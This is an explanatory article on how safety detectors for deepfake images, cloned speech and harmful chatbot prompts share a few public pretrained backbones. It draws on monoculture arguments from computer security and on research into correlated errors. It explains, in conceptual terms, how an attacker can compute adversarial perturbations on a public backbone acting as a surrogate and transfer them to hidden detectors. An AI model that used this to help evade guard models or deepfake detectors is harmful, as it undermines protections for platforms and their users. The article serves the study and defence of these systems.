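# Shared foundation model backbones as a single point of failure for detectors

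## How safety detectors are built on shared pretrained models

A safety detector is a classifier that flags content as unsafe, synthetic or otherwise unwanted. Social media platforms can use detectors to find AI-generated images among user uploads. Systems that recognise people by voice need protection against cloned speech, and chatbot operators check for harmful requests before the chatbot answers.

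Builders of safety detectors usually start with a large model, the *backbone*, that another organisation has trained on general data and that they can download. The backbone turns each input into a list of numbers, the *features*. A much smaller part, the *head*, turns the features into a verdict, and is often the only part the builder trains. A large share of published detectors now use backbones from a few public families. In computer security, a population of systems that share a component, and hence its flaws, is called a *monoculture*. If detectors inherit their backbone's flaws, they may all fail on the same input, and a person who has studied only the public backbone may get past detectors they have never seen.

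### Backbone and head

A detector of this kind computes

score = h(f(x))

where x is the input, f the backbone and h the head. The builder sets a threshold, and the detector flags whatever scores above it. Builders differ mainly in how much of this formula they train.

The simplest design keeps the backbone *frozen*, leaving its weights as released, and adds a linear head. The backbone f turns an input x into features z = f(x), and the head computes the score σ(w·z + b), a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which σ maps to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets only w and b. The best-known example comes from *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023), and later papers call it UnivFD. Its backbone is CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs to match pictures with their descriptions. CLIP reduces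 an image to 768 features, so the trained part of UnivFD has fewer than 800 numbers.

A builder can also leave the backbone frozen and give the head several layers, so that it can pick up patterns no weighted sum would capture. These heads are still tiny compared with the backbone. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) evaluated two speech detectors built on WavLM Large, a Microsoft speech model with 316.62 million parameters that anyone can download. The complete detectors have 316.93 million and 317.70 million parameters, so the builders added about 0.3 million and 1.1 million, less than 1% of each detector.

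For text, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) shrink the added part further in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*. Their detector of harmful prompts, HERALD, uses the chat model that is about to answer the prompt as its backbone. At each layer, it measures how far the model's internal state points in a "harmful" direction, which the builders worked out beforehand from labelled prompts. It condenses the resulting curve into seven numbers and feeds them to a network with 288 parameters.

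Full *fine-tuning* changes the backbone as well. The builder starts from the public weights and trains all of them together with the head, so the finished detector contains a modified backbone f′ in place of f. Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022) did this for speech in *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*. The wav2vec 2.0 model learns from unlabelled recordings in which stretches of audio are hidden. For each gap, it uses the surrounding sound to pick the right content from among decoys. In the detector, it turns a clip of about four seconds into 201 vectors of 1,024 features each. The head, a network called AASIST, detects artefacts across time and frequency and classifies the clip as genuine or fake. Training on genuine and fake speech adjusts both wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST.

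Guard models, which apply the same approach to text, are language models fine-tuned to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Meta built Llama Guard from Llama, Google built ShieldGemma from Gemma, the Allen Institute for AI built WildGuard from Mistral 7B, and Alibaba built Qwen3Guard from Qwen3. Many guard models have no separate head and use the language model's original output layer to produce the verdict as a word.

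Many current image detectors partly adapt a pretrained backbone, an approach between freezing it and fully fine-tuning it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction BA, where A and B are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. The layer then computes with W + BA. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to adapt the backbone of its detector, FOX. Training for the verdict updates 28.35 million parameters, including the head, and leaves roughly 300 million fixed.

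An outsider who downloads f has an exact copy of the feature extractor in every frozen-backbone detector, but only the starting point for the one in a fine-tuned detector.

### Why builders reuse backbones

Detectors are built on pretrained backbones mainly because this helps them handle kinds of fakes that were not in their training data. Ojha and colleagues first tested the earlier standard type of image detector, a convolutional network trained on 720,000 images. Half were real and half came from ProGAN, one of the generative adversarial networks (GANs) that dominated image generation before diffusion models. The network reached 81% accuracy on a test set of real images and fakes from another GAN, CycleGAN. When the fakes came from a latent diffusion model, its accuracy was 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and it caught only 3% of the fakes. The network had learned to detect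 the traces that GANs leave, and it classified images without those traces as real.

A detector built on a frozen backbone has less room to learn such a narrow rule. With the same ProGAN training images, UnivFD's linear head on CLIP features beat the older detector by 23 percentage points of accuracy on diffusion and autoregressive generators absent from its training. Ojha and colleagues also tested a version with no trained head, which gives a new image the label of its nearest neighbour among stored examples, and it beat the older detector by 26 points. CLIP's features therefore already contained the information that separated real images from fake ones, though nobody had trained CLIP to detect fakes.

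In the same experiments, the method needed a backbone trained on internet-scale data. Backbones trained on ImageNet, an older and much smaller dataset, did not work. Most detector builders cannot train at internet scale, so they use backbones released by a few large laboratories, which explains much of the concentration.

Yi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Audio Deepfake Detection*, describe the standard framework of recent decades as a front-end that extracts features and a back-end that classifies them, so the two-part design is older than pretrained backbones. The front-end used to be a signal-processing formula, and speech detectors built this way also did well on familiar fakes but much worse on others. On the ASVspoof 2021 benchmark, the best baseline's equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common) was 0.55% on the development data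 and 9.26% on the evaluation data.

Tak and colleagues replaced the first layer of the AASIST detector with XLS-R, a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 128 languages. They also used data augmentation, which adds artificial noise to the training audio. Together, these changes cut the equal error rate by almost 90% relative to their baseline. Some of the improvement came from the augmentation, but XLS-R also made the detector better at identifying fakes, even though XLS-R had learned only from genuine speech.

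The effect of the backbone is easiest to see when the head is simple. *WavLM model ensemble for audio deepfake detection* (2024) put the same logistic regression on a series of frozen speech models. Equal error rates ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 0.96% with the two-billion-parameter XLS-R. The test clips came from a contest's development data, so the best figure probably makes the detector look more accurate than it is. The test data is less likely to account for the wide spread between backbones, and that spread gives every builder a reason to choose the same few top-performing models.

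Reusing pretrained models also saves time and memory. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) calls full fine-tuning of speech backbones effective but resource-intensive, and *Temporal Variability and Multi-Viewed Self-Supervised Representations to Tackle the ASVspoof5 Deepfake Challenge* (2024) cites limited time and a very large training set as reasons for freezing layers. The savings are larger for text. Mohammad and Bayazıt put the memory needed for a guard model with seven billion parameters at about 14 gigabytes, and for HERALD's stored directions at 262 kilobytes. On eight benchmarks, HERALD's version for the language model OLMo2-7B averaged an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 89.3, against 87.8 for the best of four guard models. The versions for Llama, Mistral and Qwen scored between 84.7 and 86.3, below that guard model but above the other three.

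The successors to UnivFD and the first wav2vec 2.0 detectors keep their design but change the backbone. For images, Giakoumoglou and colleagues report that models trained on image–text pairs, like CLIP, were long the standard choice, but that results now favour DINOv2 and DINOv3, which Meta trained on images alone. FOX, built on DINOv3, reaches an average AUROC of 97.4% on 14 generators absent from its training. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive (here a fake) above a random negative (a real image), so guessing gives 50%.

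Studies rank the pretrained models differently. *TAP into the Patch Tokens* (2026) compared six families of frozen vision models, each with a single linear layer on top, and found that two relatives of CLIP, SigLIP2 and Perception Encoder, scored higher than both DINO versions. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found that Perception Encoder scored lower than DINOv3 with a linear head, but that its features separated real and generated images more clearly at close range. All three works start from a public model, though they disagree about which one to build on.

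The choice of backbone has changed less in speech detection. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) names wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM as the favoured front-ends, usually paired with one of three types of head. *Profiling the Voice* (2026) gives technical reasons for the preference: wav2vec 2.0 retains phase information that helps expose breaks in synthetic speech, while WavLM was pretrained to remove noise, so it holds up better on poor recordings.

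### Which detectors use which backbone

Two contests at the 2026 NTIRE workshop on image processing provide the closest thing to a count of backbone use. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte et al., 2026) describes one in which teams had to detect manipulated faces in degraded images. Of the 14 final entries, 11 use a DINO model, a CLIP-type model or both. At least five start from the same model, CLIP ViT-L/14, which is also UnivFD's backbone.

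The other contest covered AI-generated images of every kind. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) ranks nine teams, all of which used DINO or CLIP-type backbones. The top two teams used only DINOv3 and scored 97% AUROC on distorted images. The third team used a CLIP-type backbone and scored 93%.

These counts are limited because five teams entered both contests and so appear twice, and because both reports describe the more successful or more persistent entrants. The counts also don't establish what platforms run in practice. Commercial tools such as Hive are proprietary, and *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) tested Hive from the outside.

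The contests also show that practice has moved far from UnivFD's recipe. The winner of the deepfake contest adapted DINOv3 with LoRA and scored 92% AUROC on the public test set. A frozen DINOv3 with a linear head came last, at 60%. That entry also used a smaller version of DINOv3 and only the 1,000 official training images, so freezing may not be the only reason for its low score.

For speech, *ASVspoof 5* (2024) reports on a contest whose "open condition" let teams use outside models. Most of the strong entries in that condition used features from pretrained models such as wav2vec 2.0. *SZU-AFS Antispoofing System for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024), for instance, used three such models, WavLM, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) fine-tuned the base version of wav2vec 2.0.

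The organisers' rules caused part of this crowding by barring models trained on the test set's source data. *Exploring WavLM Back-ends for Speech Spoofing and Deepfake Detection* (2024) notes that WavLM Base complied. The builders of the WavLM ensemble chose it after getting better results from larger models that the rules excluded.

| Detector | Content | Backbone | Use of the backbone | Source |
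|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | images | CLIP ViT-L/14 | frozen, linear head | Ojha and colleagues |
| FOX | images | DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | LoRA | Giakoumoglou and colleagues |
| MICV (contest winner) | images | six DINOv3 models | full fine-tuning | Gushchin and colleagues |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard | images | EVA-CLIP | LoRA | Gushchin and colleagues |
| DINO-MAC (contest winner) | faces | DINOv3-Large | LoRA | Hopf and colleagues |
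| wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST | speech | XLS-R | full fine-tuning | Tak and colleagues |
| XMUspeech, open condition | speech | wav2vec 2.0 Base | fine-tuning | *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* |
| WavLM-Nes2Net | speech | WavLM Large | frozen, deeper head | *On Deepfake Voice Detection* |
| WavLM-HM-Conformer | speech | WavLM | frozen, deeper head | *When Normality Shifts* |
| HERALD | prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo2-7B or Qwen3-8B | frozen, small head | Mohammad and Bayazıt |

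### The vocabulary of attacks

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, computed to make a model misclassify it. An example is a generated portrait whose pixels shift by amounts no viewer would notice, after which the detector scores it as a photograph. Mavali and colleagues write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. In the notation used above, the attacker looks for the altered input x′ that maximises

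L(h(f(x′)), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where y is the correct label, L measures how wrong the detector's output is, and ε caps the size of the change. Among all inputs close enough to the original, the attacker wants the one on which the detector errs most.

Solving this directly requires access to the detector. An attacker without it can use a *surrogate model*, which they can inspect and use in place of the hidden target. For example, a downloaded copy of CLIP with a home-made head could serve as a surrogate for a platform's image detector. A perturbation *transfers* if it is made on one model and also works against another, as when the portrait that fools the home-made detector also gets past the platform's. According to Mavali and colleagues, transfer depends on how similar the surrogate and target are, which is why a shared backbone interests attackers so much.

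Attackers also differ in what they know. In a *white-box* attack, they know the whole detector, as a platform's own engineers do when they test it with access to the weights. In a *grey-box* attack, they know only part of it, here the backbone. For example, an outsider may have learned that the platform uses CLIP ViT-L/14 but never seen the head. In a *black-box* attack, they know none of the internals and can at most submit images and see the verdicts. Grey-box and black-box attacks are less distinct when most detectors of a given type use one of a few public backbones, because an outsider then has a good chance of guessing the backbone correctly.

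*Attack success rate* is the share of correctly classified inputs that the detector misclassifies after the attack. If a detector catches 90 of 100 fakes, and perturbations make it miss 27 of those 90, the rate is 30%. Mavali and colleagues avoid the measure because, they argue, it doesn't distinguish a powerful attack from a detector that was already weak. Counting only inputs that the detector classified correctly before the attack partly addresses that objection, but inputs it barely got right still count the same as those it got right by a wide margin.

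The evaluations rely mainly on AUROC, which needs no threshold. Under attack, AUROC can fall below 50%, which is worse than guessing. An AUROC of 10% means the detector gives a real photograph a higher "fake" score than a perturbed fake nine times in ten.

### What makes a backbone a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose failure causes everything that depends on it to fail. A backbone is one only if several detectors share it, a flaw in it affects their verdicts, and no independent check backs them up.

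The contests and the table show that detectors share model families, but not necessarily identical models. DINOv3 comes in several sizes. The last-placed contest entry used the base model, while the runner-up in the image contest used the seven-billion-parameter version. Fine-tuning then changes each builder's copy. Experiments are needed to determine whether a flaw in one member of the family also appears in the others.

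The head also affects whether a flaw in the backbone changes the verdict. If a harmless input x and a harmful input x′ produce identical features, f(x) = f(x′), every head on that frozen backbone must give them the same score, however many layers it has. More often, the features differ by some amount δ, and a linear head's weighted sum changes by w·δ. If w gives little weight to the features that changed, the verdict stays the same, even when δ is large. A disturbance in the backbone can therefore fool one detector but not another that shares it.

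A second detector may not be an independent check, because it may fail for the same reason as the first. In the deepfake contest, the team Ant International combined two classifiers it called "architecturally diverse", but both run on DINOv3. The team INTSIG said it added a CLIP-type model to its DINOv3 detectors to reduce correlated errors. Checking cryptographically signed metadata in an image file does not require a backbone, but Mavali and colleagues note that anyone can remove the metadata before posting the image.

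Two questions remain, and their answers may differ. The first is whether detectors that share a backbone miss the same items more often than their separate error rates would predict, even when no one is attacking them. The second is whether an attacker with only the public backbone can compute perturbations that defeat detectors whose heads they have never seen, and whether the attack still works after builders have fine-tuned their copies.

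## The monoculture argument in computer security and automated decisions

In the 2000s, security researchers argued about the risk of attackers exploiting flaws in a shared operating system. Around 2021, computer scientists returned to the subject with hiring and lending algorithms in mind, and asked what harm a shared component can do when nobody attacks it. Much of this work applies to detectors, but the comparison with software fails in some important ways.

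### One operating system, one exploit

The best-known statement of the security argument is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), by seven security specialists. Its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had warned against Microsoft's dominance since the US antitrust case of the 1990s, but said the seven had reached their conclusions independently. By one market researcher's count, Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.

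Geer and colleagues worried most about worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. A worm gets in through a flaw in the target's software, so its writer needs a working method for each kind of software on a network. If nearly all the machines run Windows, one method works on nearly all of them. NIMDA and Slammer, two worms of the time, spread fast because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Each infected machine then attacked others, and Geer and colleagues call the result a cascade failure.

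Identical backups protect against random failures, but not against an attack on a flaw they share. If one of a hospital's two identical generators breaks down by chance, the other will probably keep running, but a worm that can infect one computer can also infect an identical one. Geer and colleagues therefore distinguish redundancy (having spares) from diversification (having spares of a different kind). A platform that runs two copies of the same image detector has redundancy but no diversification. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the installed machines in a critical industry or in government.

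Besides sameness, they blamed the complexity of Microsoft's code and the pace of its mandatory patches, 39 by mid-September 2003, or about one every six days. Few users could keep up. When Slammer struck, the patch for the flaw it used was already six months old. Sameness determined how far the worm could spread, but it could infect machines only because so many people had not installed the patch.

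### Which attacks diversity stops

Critics mostly accepted that identical machines share flaws, but doubted that variety was worth the cost. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a printed exchange, Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their aircraft, even though flying as many types as possible would keep one design defect from grounding the fleet. They do so because extra types cost more to buy, operate and maintain.

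Schneier, who wrote *CyberInsecurity* with six others, conceded much of this in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He argued that one operating system locked down by experts is safer than two configured by less expert staff. Computers with the same operating system also differ in their firewalls, antivirus software and patches, which helps explain why the Storm worm hit only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion potential victims. And a company that pays to run two systems gets very little diversity. Schneier wrote that in computing "two is little better than one", whereas South American potatoes owe their resilience to hundreds of varieties.

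Birman and Schneider argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that the conventional view of monocultures is oversimplified and misleading. Their argument relies on distinguishing between kinds of attack, as they had done after a 2007 workshop on a US Air Force plan to give all new desktop computers virtually the same software. The workshop report is *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008).

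A *configuration attack* exploits a mistake in a machine's set-up. A monoculture helps prevent these attacks, because experts can check one standard set-up thoroughly, while a network with many set-ups almost certainly has a mistake somewhere. A *technology attack* exploits a flaw in the software, as the Windows worms did, and a monoculture amplifies such attacks. A *trust attack* starts from one compromised machine and exploits the trust that neighbouring machines place in it. Diversity makes trust attacks easier, since the attacker can choose among machines with different flaws and needs to break into only one.

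Birman and Schneider thought configuration attacks were probably the most common, though nobody gave the workshop data on this. They recommended that the Air Force go ahead with its monoculture and add *artificial diversity*. Windows Vista, for example, could place parts of the operating system at random memory addresses. An exploit that relies on exact addresses then usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. This protection is probabilistic, and a crash is still harmful where a system has to stay available.

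An adversarial perturbation made on a shared backbone resembles a technology attack, which a monoculture makes worse. A badly chosen threshold is more like a configuration error, and builders may make fewer such errors if they all use one well-documented design.

In a 2007 column for Communications of the ACM, David Parnas also questioned whether diversity was the right remedy. Parnas argued that diversity makes a system more reliable only under four conditions. The system must still work when one part fails (redundancy), and one part's failure must not make another's more likely (independence). The parts must differ enough to share no design faults (deep diversity), and they must work well together (interoperability). Parnas thought that the computer systems of the time met none of these conditions well.

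Detectors do better on two of them. Two detectors with different backbones can score the same image without exchanging data, and when one misses a fake, the other can still flag it. Independence and deep diversity remain in doubt. Parnas remarked that programmers often overlook the same situations and so write different programs that fail on the same cases. An experiment from the 1980s had tested this.

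### Programs that people write separately still fail together

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The method is appealing because if two versions fail independently, each on one input in a thousand, both fail on only one input in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether real programs fail independently.

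Twenty-seven students at two universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The experimenters told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, drawn separately for each program because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and checked the results against a 28th program that had already gone through several million tests.

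The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99.03% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were subtle misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, which suggests that the students hadn't copied the faults from their classmates. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different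 people go wrong in the same places.

They cautioned that the programs had at most about 1,000 lines and that other applications might behave differently. Joint failures affected only 0.13% of inputs, so N-version programming with voting could still improve reliability, though by less than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would suggest.

Two detectors with different backbones may miss the same fakes because those fakes are hard to spot, so correlated errors don't prove that a shared backbone caused them. Researchers have to compare how often detectors miss the same fakes when they share a backbone and when they don't.

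For a long time, only safety-critical systems used N-version programming, because writing N versions costs about N times as much as writing one. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs cheap enough that people are experimenting with multiple versions again. Detector builders would find it harder to do the same, because most of them can't train their own backbone.

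### A more accurate algorithm can make joint decisions worse

Shared errors can also do harm when every decision-maker has good reason to use the shared tool. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates either by its own method or with an algorithm that one vendor supplies to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

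Their main theorem needs two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better on average when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however accurate the private methods are, there is a more accurate shared algorithm that each firm will prefer regardless of what the other does. Yet the two firms would make better hires overall if both kept their private methods.

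For example, suppose that hiring the best of three applicants is worth 1 and hiring either of the others is worth practically nothing. Rankings follow the Mallows model, which the theorem covers, and in which each pair of applicants in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2 for private rankings and 2.2 for the algorithm, a private ranking puts the best applicant first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm does so 60.2%.

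If both firms use the algorithm, they miss the best applicant only when that person is last in the shared ranking. This happens 12.4% of the time, so one of the firms hires the best applicant 87.6% of the time.

If both firms rank privately, whichever hires first gets the best applicant 57.1% of the time. In the remaining 42.9% of cases, it takes one of the others. The second firm then consults its own ranking, which puts the best applicant above the remaining rival 73.0% of the time. The total is

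0.571 + 0.429 × 0.730 = 0.884

or 88.4%, which beats the shared algorithm. Under the algorithm, the second firm rescues the best applicant in only about 69% of the cases where the first firm goes wrong, because it relies on the ranking that misled the first.

| Rankings in use | Firm A hires the best applicant | Firm B hires the best applicant | Either firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both private | 44.2% | 44.2% | 88.4% |
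| A uses the algorithm, B ranks privately | 46.3% | 43.1% | 89.4% |
| Both use the algorithm | 43.8% | 43.8% | 87.6% |

Each firm is more likely to hire the best applicant if it switches to the algorithm, whatever the other does. Switching raises A's chance from 44.2% to 46.3% if B ranks privately, and from 43.1% to 43.8% if B already uses the algorithm. But if both switch, each firm's chance ends up at 43.8%, below the 44.2% it started with. The chance that one of the two hires the best applicant is highest when only one uses the algorithm.

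The loss in this example is under one percentage point, and Kleinberg and Raghavan also found modest losses in their own examples. In one with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average gain was 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, the loss was about 4%. The effect also depends on how the rankings err. Sharing makes no difference in one standard model of these errors, while in another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

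Unlike firms hiring from the same pool of candidates, platforms don't compete for the fakes they detect, and any number of them can flag the same one. Suppose two platforms have independent detectors that each miss 10% of fakes. Their *joint miss rate*, the share of unwanted items that all detectors in a set fail to flag, is 1%. If both switch to a single detector that misses 8%, each platform improves, but the joint miss rate rises to 8%. The shared detector is therefore worse if one alert is enough to get a fake taken down everywhere. It is better if a fake can do its damage by getting past just one platform, since 19% of fakes get past at least one of the independent detectors.

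Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be rejected by every decision-maker at once. They do find that several algorithms provide more information than one, if the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the others. Detector backbones may not meet that condition. For instance, the same simple head works much better on some speech backbones than on others, so a builder who gives up the best backbone for variety could lose more than they gain.

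### What separate training can repair

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report by Bommasani and colleagues, applied the monoculture argument to pretrained models. They warned that a foundation model, their term for a large model that others adapt, passes its defects to all the models built from it. They also said that homogenisation is not inevitable. Some of them later measured whether systems with shared components fail the same people.

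Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask how much training can reduce this problem. In their set-up, a learner has one dataset and must produce k accurate classifiers. They study the probability that all k misclassify a given input x. If a single classifier errs on x with probability q, and each one has its own full-sized dataset, all k err with probability q^k. They ask how close the learner can get to q^k with only one dataset.

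The answer depends on where the errors come from. Some come from random choices during training, and then it helps to train again on the same data with new random choices. The proof requires the training method to be stable: with the random choices fixed, two different datasets must lead to the same prediction on x with probability at least 1 − ρ. If q is also below one half, then for most datasets (a share of at least 1 − √ρ) the probability that all k classifiers err on x is at most

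(2q + √ρ)^k

For instance, with q = 5% and ρ = 1%, three classifiers all err at most 0.8% of the time on at least 90% of datasets.

Other errors come from gaps in the data, which new random choices can't fill. Suppose a fraction p of all inputs belongs to some rare kind. A dataset of N examples contains none of that kind with probability (1 − p)^N, and every classifier trained on it may fail on that kind, no matter how many classifiers are trained. With N = t/p, the probability is roughly e^(−t), so pushing it below 1% takes t of about 4.6, and below 0.01% about 9.2. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no learner can avoid this logarithmic growth in the data needed. For image detectors, the rare kind could be the output of a new generator that is missing from a training set several builders share.

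In a short appendix, they add a shared backbone. Let q_B be the probability that a detector built on backbone B errs on x. If k builders use the same backbone but otherwise work independently, the probability that all of their detectors err is the average of q_B^k over the backbones they might have been given. If each builder has an independently trained backbone, the probability is (the average of q_B)^k. The first probability is never smaller than the second, and the difference grows as q_B varies more between backbones.

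Suppose one backbone in ten has a blind spot at x. Detectors built on it err 90% of the time, and detectors built on any other backbone err 1% of the time. On average, a single detector errs 9.9% of the time. Three detectors all err at once about 0.1% of the time if their backbones were trained independently, but 7.3% of the time if they share one. New heads generally can't repair the blind spot, because it lies in the backbone, which every builder leaves unchanged.

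The appendix doesn't measure how much real backbones vary, and the gap in the example comes from the numbers chosen for it. Independent training is also an idealisation, since public models may share training data. The theorems concern errors on ordinary inputs, but someone who deliberately looks for a blind spot will find it more often than by chance.

### Where the software analogy breaks down

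As with the Windows machines of 2003, an attacker doesn't have to guess much about a detector built on a public backbone. But unlike an infected computer, a fooled detector doesn't attack others. It only lets an item through, so the failure doesn't cascade, although a person can post the same perturbed image on many platforms.

Exploits also depend more on the exact details of their target than perturbations do. An exploit generally works on every machine that has the flaw and the same set-up, and fails on machines without the flaw. This is why address randomisation breaks many exploits just by moving a program's parts around in memory.

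The effect of a perturbation changes more gradually as detector heads differ. The same shift in a frozen backbone's features can fool one head and not another, depending on how much weight each gives to the features that moved. Two heads with similar weights react almost alike, so a slightly different head offers little protection. An attacker who hasn't seen a detector's head can't know how similar it is to their own, so researchers have to measure how often attacks on hidden detectors succeed.

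A low success rate for attacks gives less protection when the attacker needs only one of many fakes to pass. Suppose 30% of perturbed fakes get past a hidden detector. An attacker who needs one particular portrait to pass has a 30% chance, but one with ten fakes, any of which will do, gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%, if the outcomes are independent.

Backbones are harder to repair than operating systems. A software flaw usually sits in an identifiable piece of code, which the vendor can correct without changing most of the program. A backbone's sensitivity to perturbations depends on millions of weights that training adjusted together, so someone has to retrain the model. The new version produces different features, so builders also have to retrain every head they fitted to the old ones. Updating the original backbone doesn't fix fine-tuned detectors, because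 they contain their own altered copies of it.

Geer and colleagues complained that users delayed installing patches and that patches regularly created new flaws. But a Windows user who installed the right patch was safe from Slammer, whereas a builder who moves to a retrained backbone may still be exposed to new perturbations that an attacker computes on the new weights, particularly if those weights are also public.

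## How often models make the same mistakes without an attacker

Two detectors can miss the same fake even when nobody has altered it to fool them. How often this happens depends on each detector's miss rate and on their *error correlation*, which is how much more often they make mistakes on the same inputs than they would if their errors were independent. Most large studies of error correlation cover language models that answer questions or check claims, so they provide only indirect evidence about detectors.

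### From two miss rates to a joint miss rate

Suppose two detectors have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and someone picks an unwanted item at random. Let E₁ be 1 if the first detector misses the item and 0 if it flags it, and define E₂ the same way for the second detector. Both miss the item exactly when E₁E₂ = 1, so the joint miss rate is the average of E₁E₂. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is this average minus the product of their separate averages:

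cov(E₁, E₂) = joint miss rate − p₁p₂

The error correlation r is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Independent detectors would miss together at the rate p₁p₂, and the correlation adds the rest. If each detector misses 10% of fakes, the formula gives these results:

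| Error correlation r | Joint miss rate | Share of one detector's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The separate miss rates also limit the joint one, whatever the correlation:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The share of fakes that two detectors both miss can't be higher than the better detector's miss rate. It can be as low as zero unless the two miss rates add up to more than 100%. For instance, if one detector misses 60% of fakes and the other misses 70%, at least 30% of fakes must get past both.

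If two detectors have miss rates of 10% and 5%, they both miss 0.5% of cases when their misses are independent, and up to 5% when they aren't. Even at 5%, the correlation between their misses is only about 0.69, because two detectors with different miss rates can't make all the same mistakes. A moderate correlation can therefore mean that the weaker detector catches nothing the better one misses.

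Correlation between errors matters more when detectors are accurate. Two detectors that each miss 1% of fakes would both miss 0.01% of them if their errors were independent, but 0.27%, or 27 times as many, if their errors were correlated at r = 0.26. If each detector missed 10%, the same correlation would multiply the joint miss rate by only 3.3.

The formula can also be used to estimate how much accuracy a platform can give up for a different backbone before the benefit disappears. Suppose a platform runs two detectors that each miss 10% of fakes, with r = 0.36, and rebuilding one on a different backbone lowers r to 0.26. The joint miss rate drops from 4.2% to 3.3% if the rebuilt detector is as accurate as the old one, but stays at 4.2% if it misses nearly 15% of fakes.

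Pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more detectors all miss the same case, so that has to be counted directly. If each of three detectors misses 10% of cases and each pair jointly misses 3.3%, the share that all three miss could be anything from zero to 3.3%.

### Pairing models from different families

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how much each part of the formula contributes in practice. In the study, 15 open-weight language models judged whether claims were true. The models came from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J) and ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets and included short statements of fact and film reviews paired with a statement about the reviewer's opinion. The paper uses the term *false agreement* for cases where two models both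 accept a false claim. The false-agreement rate is a joint miss rate, with false claims in place of fakes.

The experiment measured each model's judgement in two ways. The first was the probability the model gave to answering "Yes" in its text output. The second was a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations while the model's weights stay fixed. A probe has the same form as a linear head on a frozen backbone, so the setup is close to the design of many detectors, although its task is claim checking. Some probes were mass-mean probes, which use the direction from the average activation for false claims to the average for true ones, and the others were ordinary logistic regressions.

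With thresholds set so that both methods accepted the same number of claims, text outputs produced 13.3% false agreement and mass-mean probes produced 9.1%. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy. The part of false agreement that independent errors would produce fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

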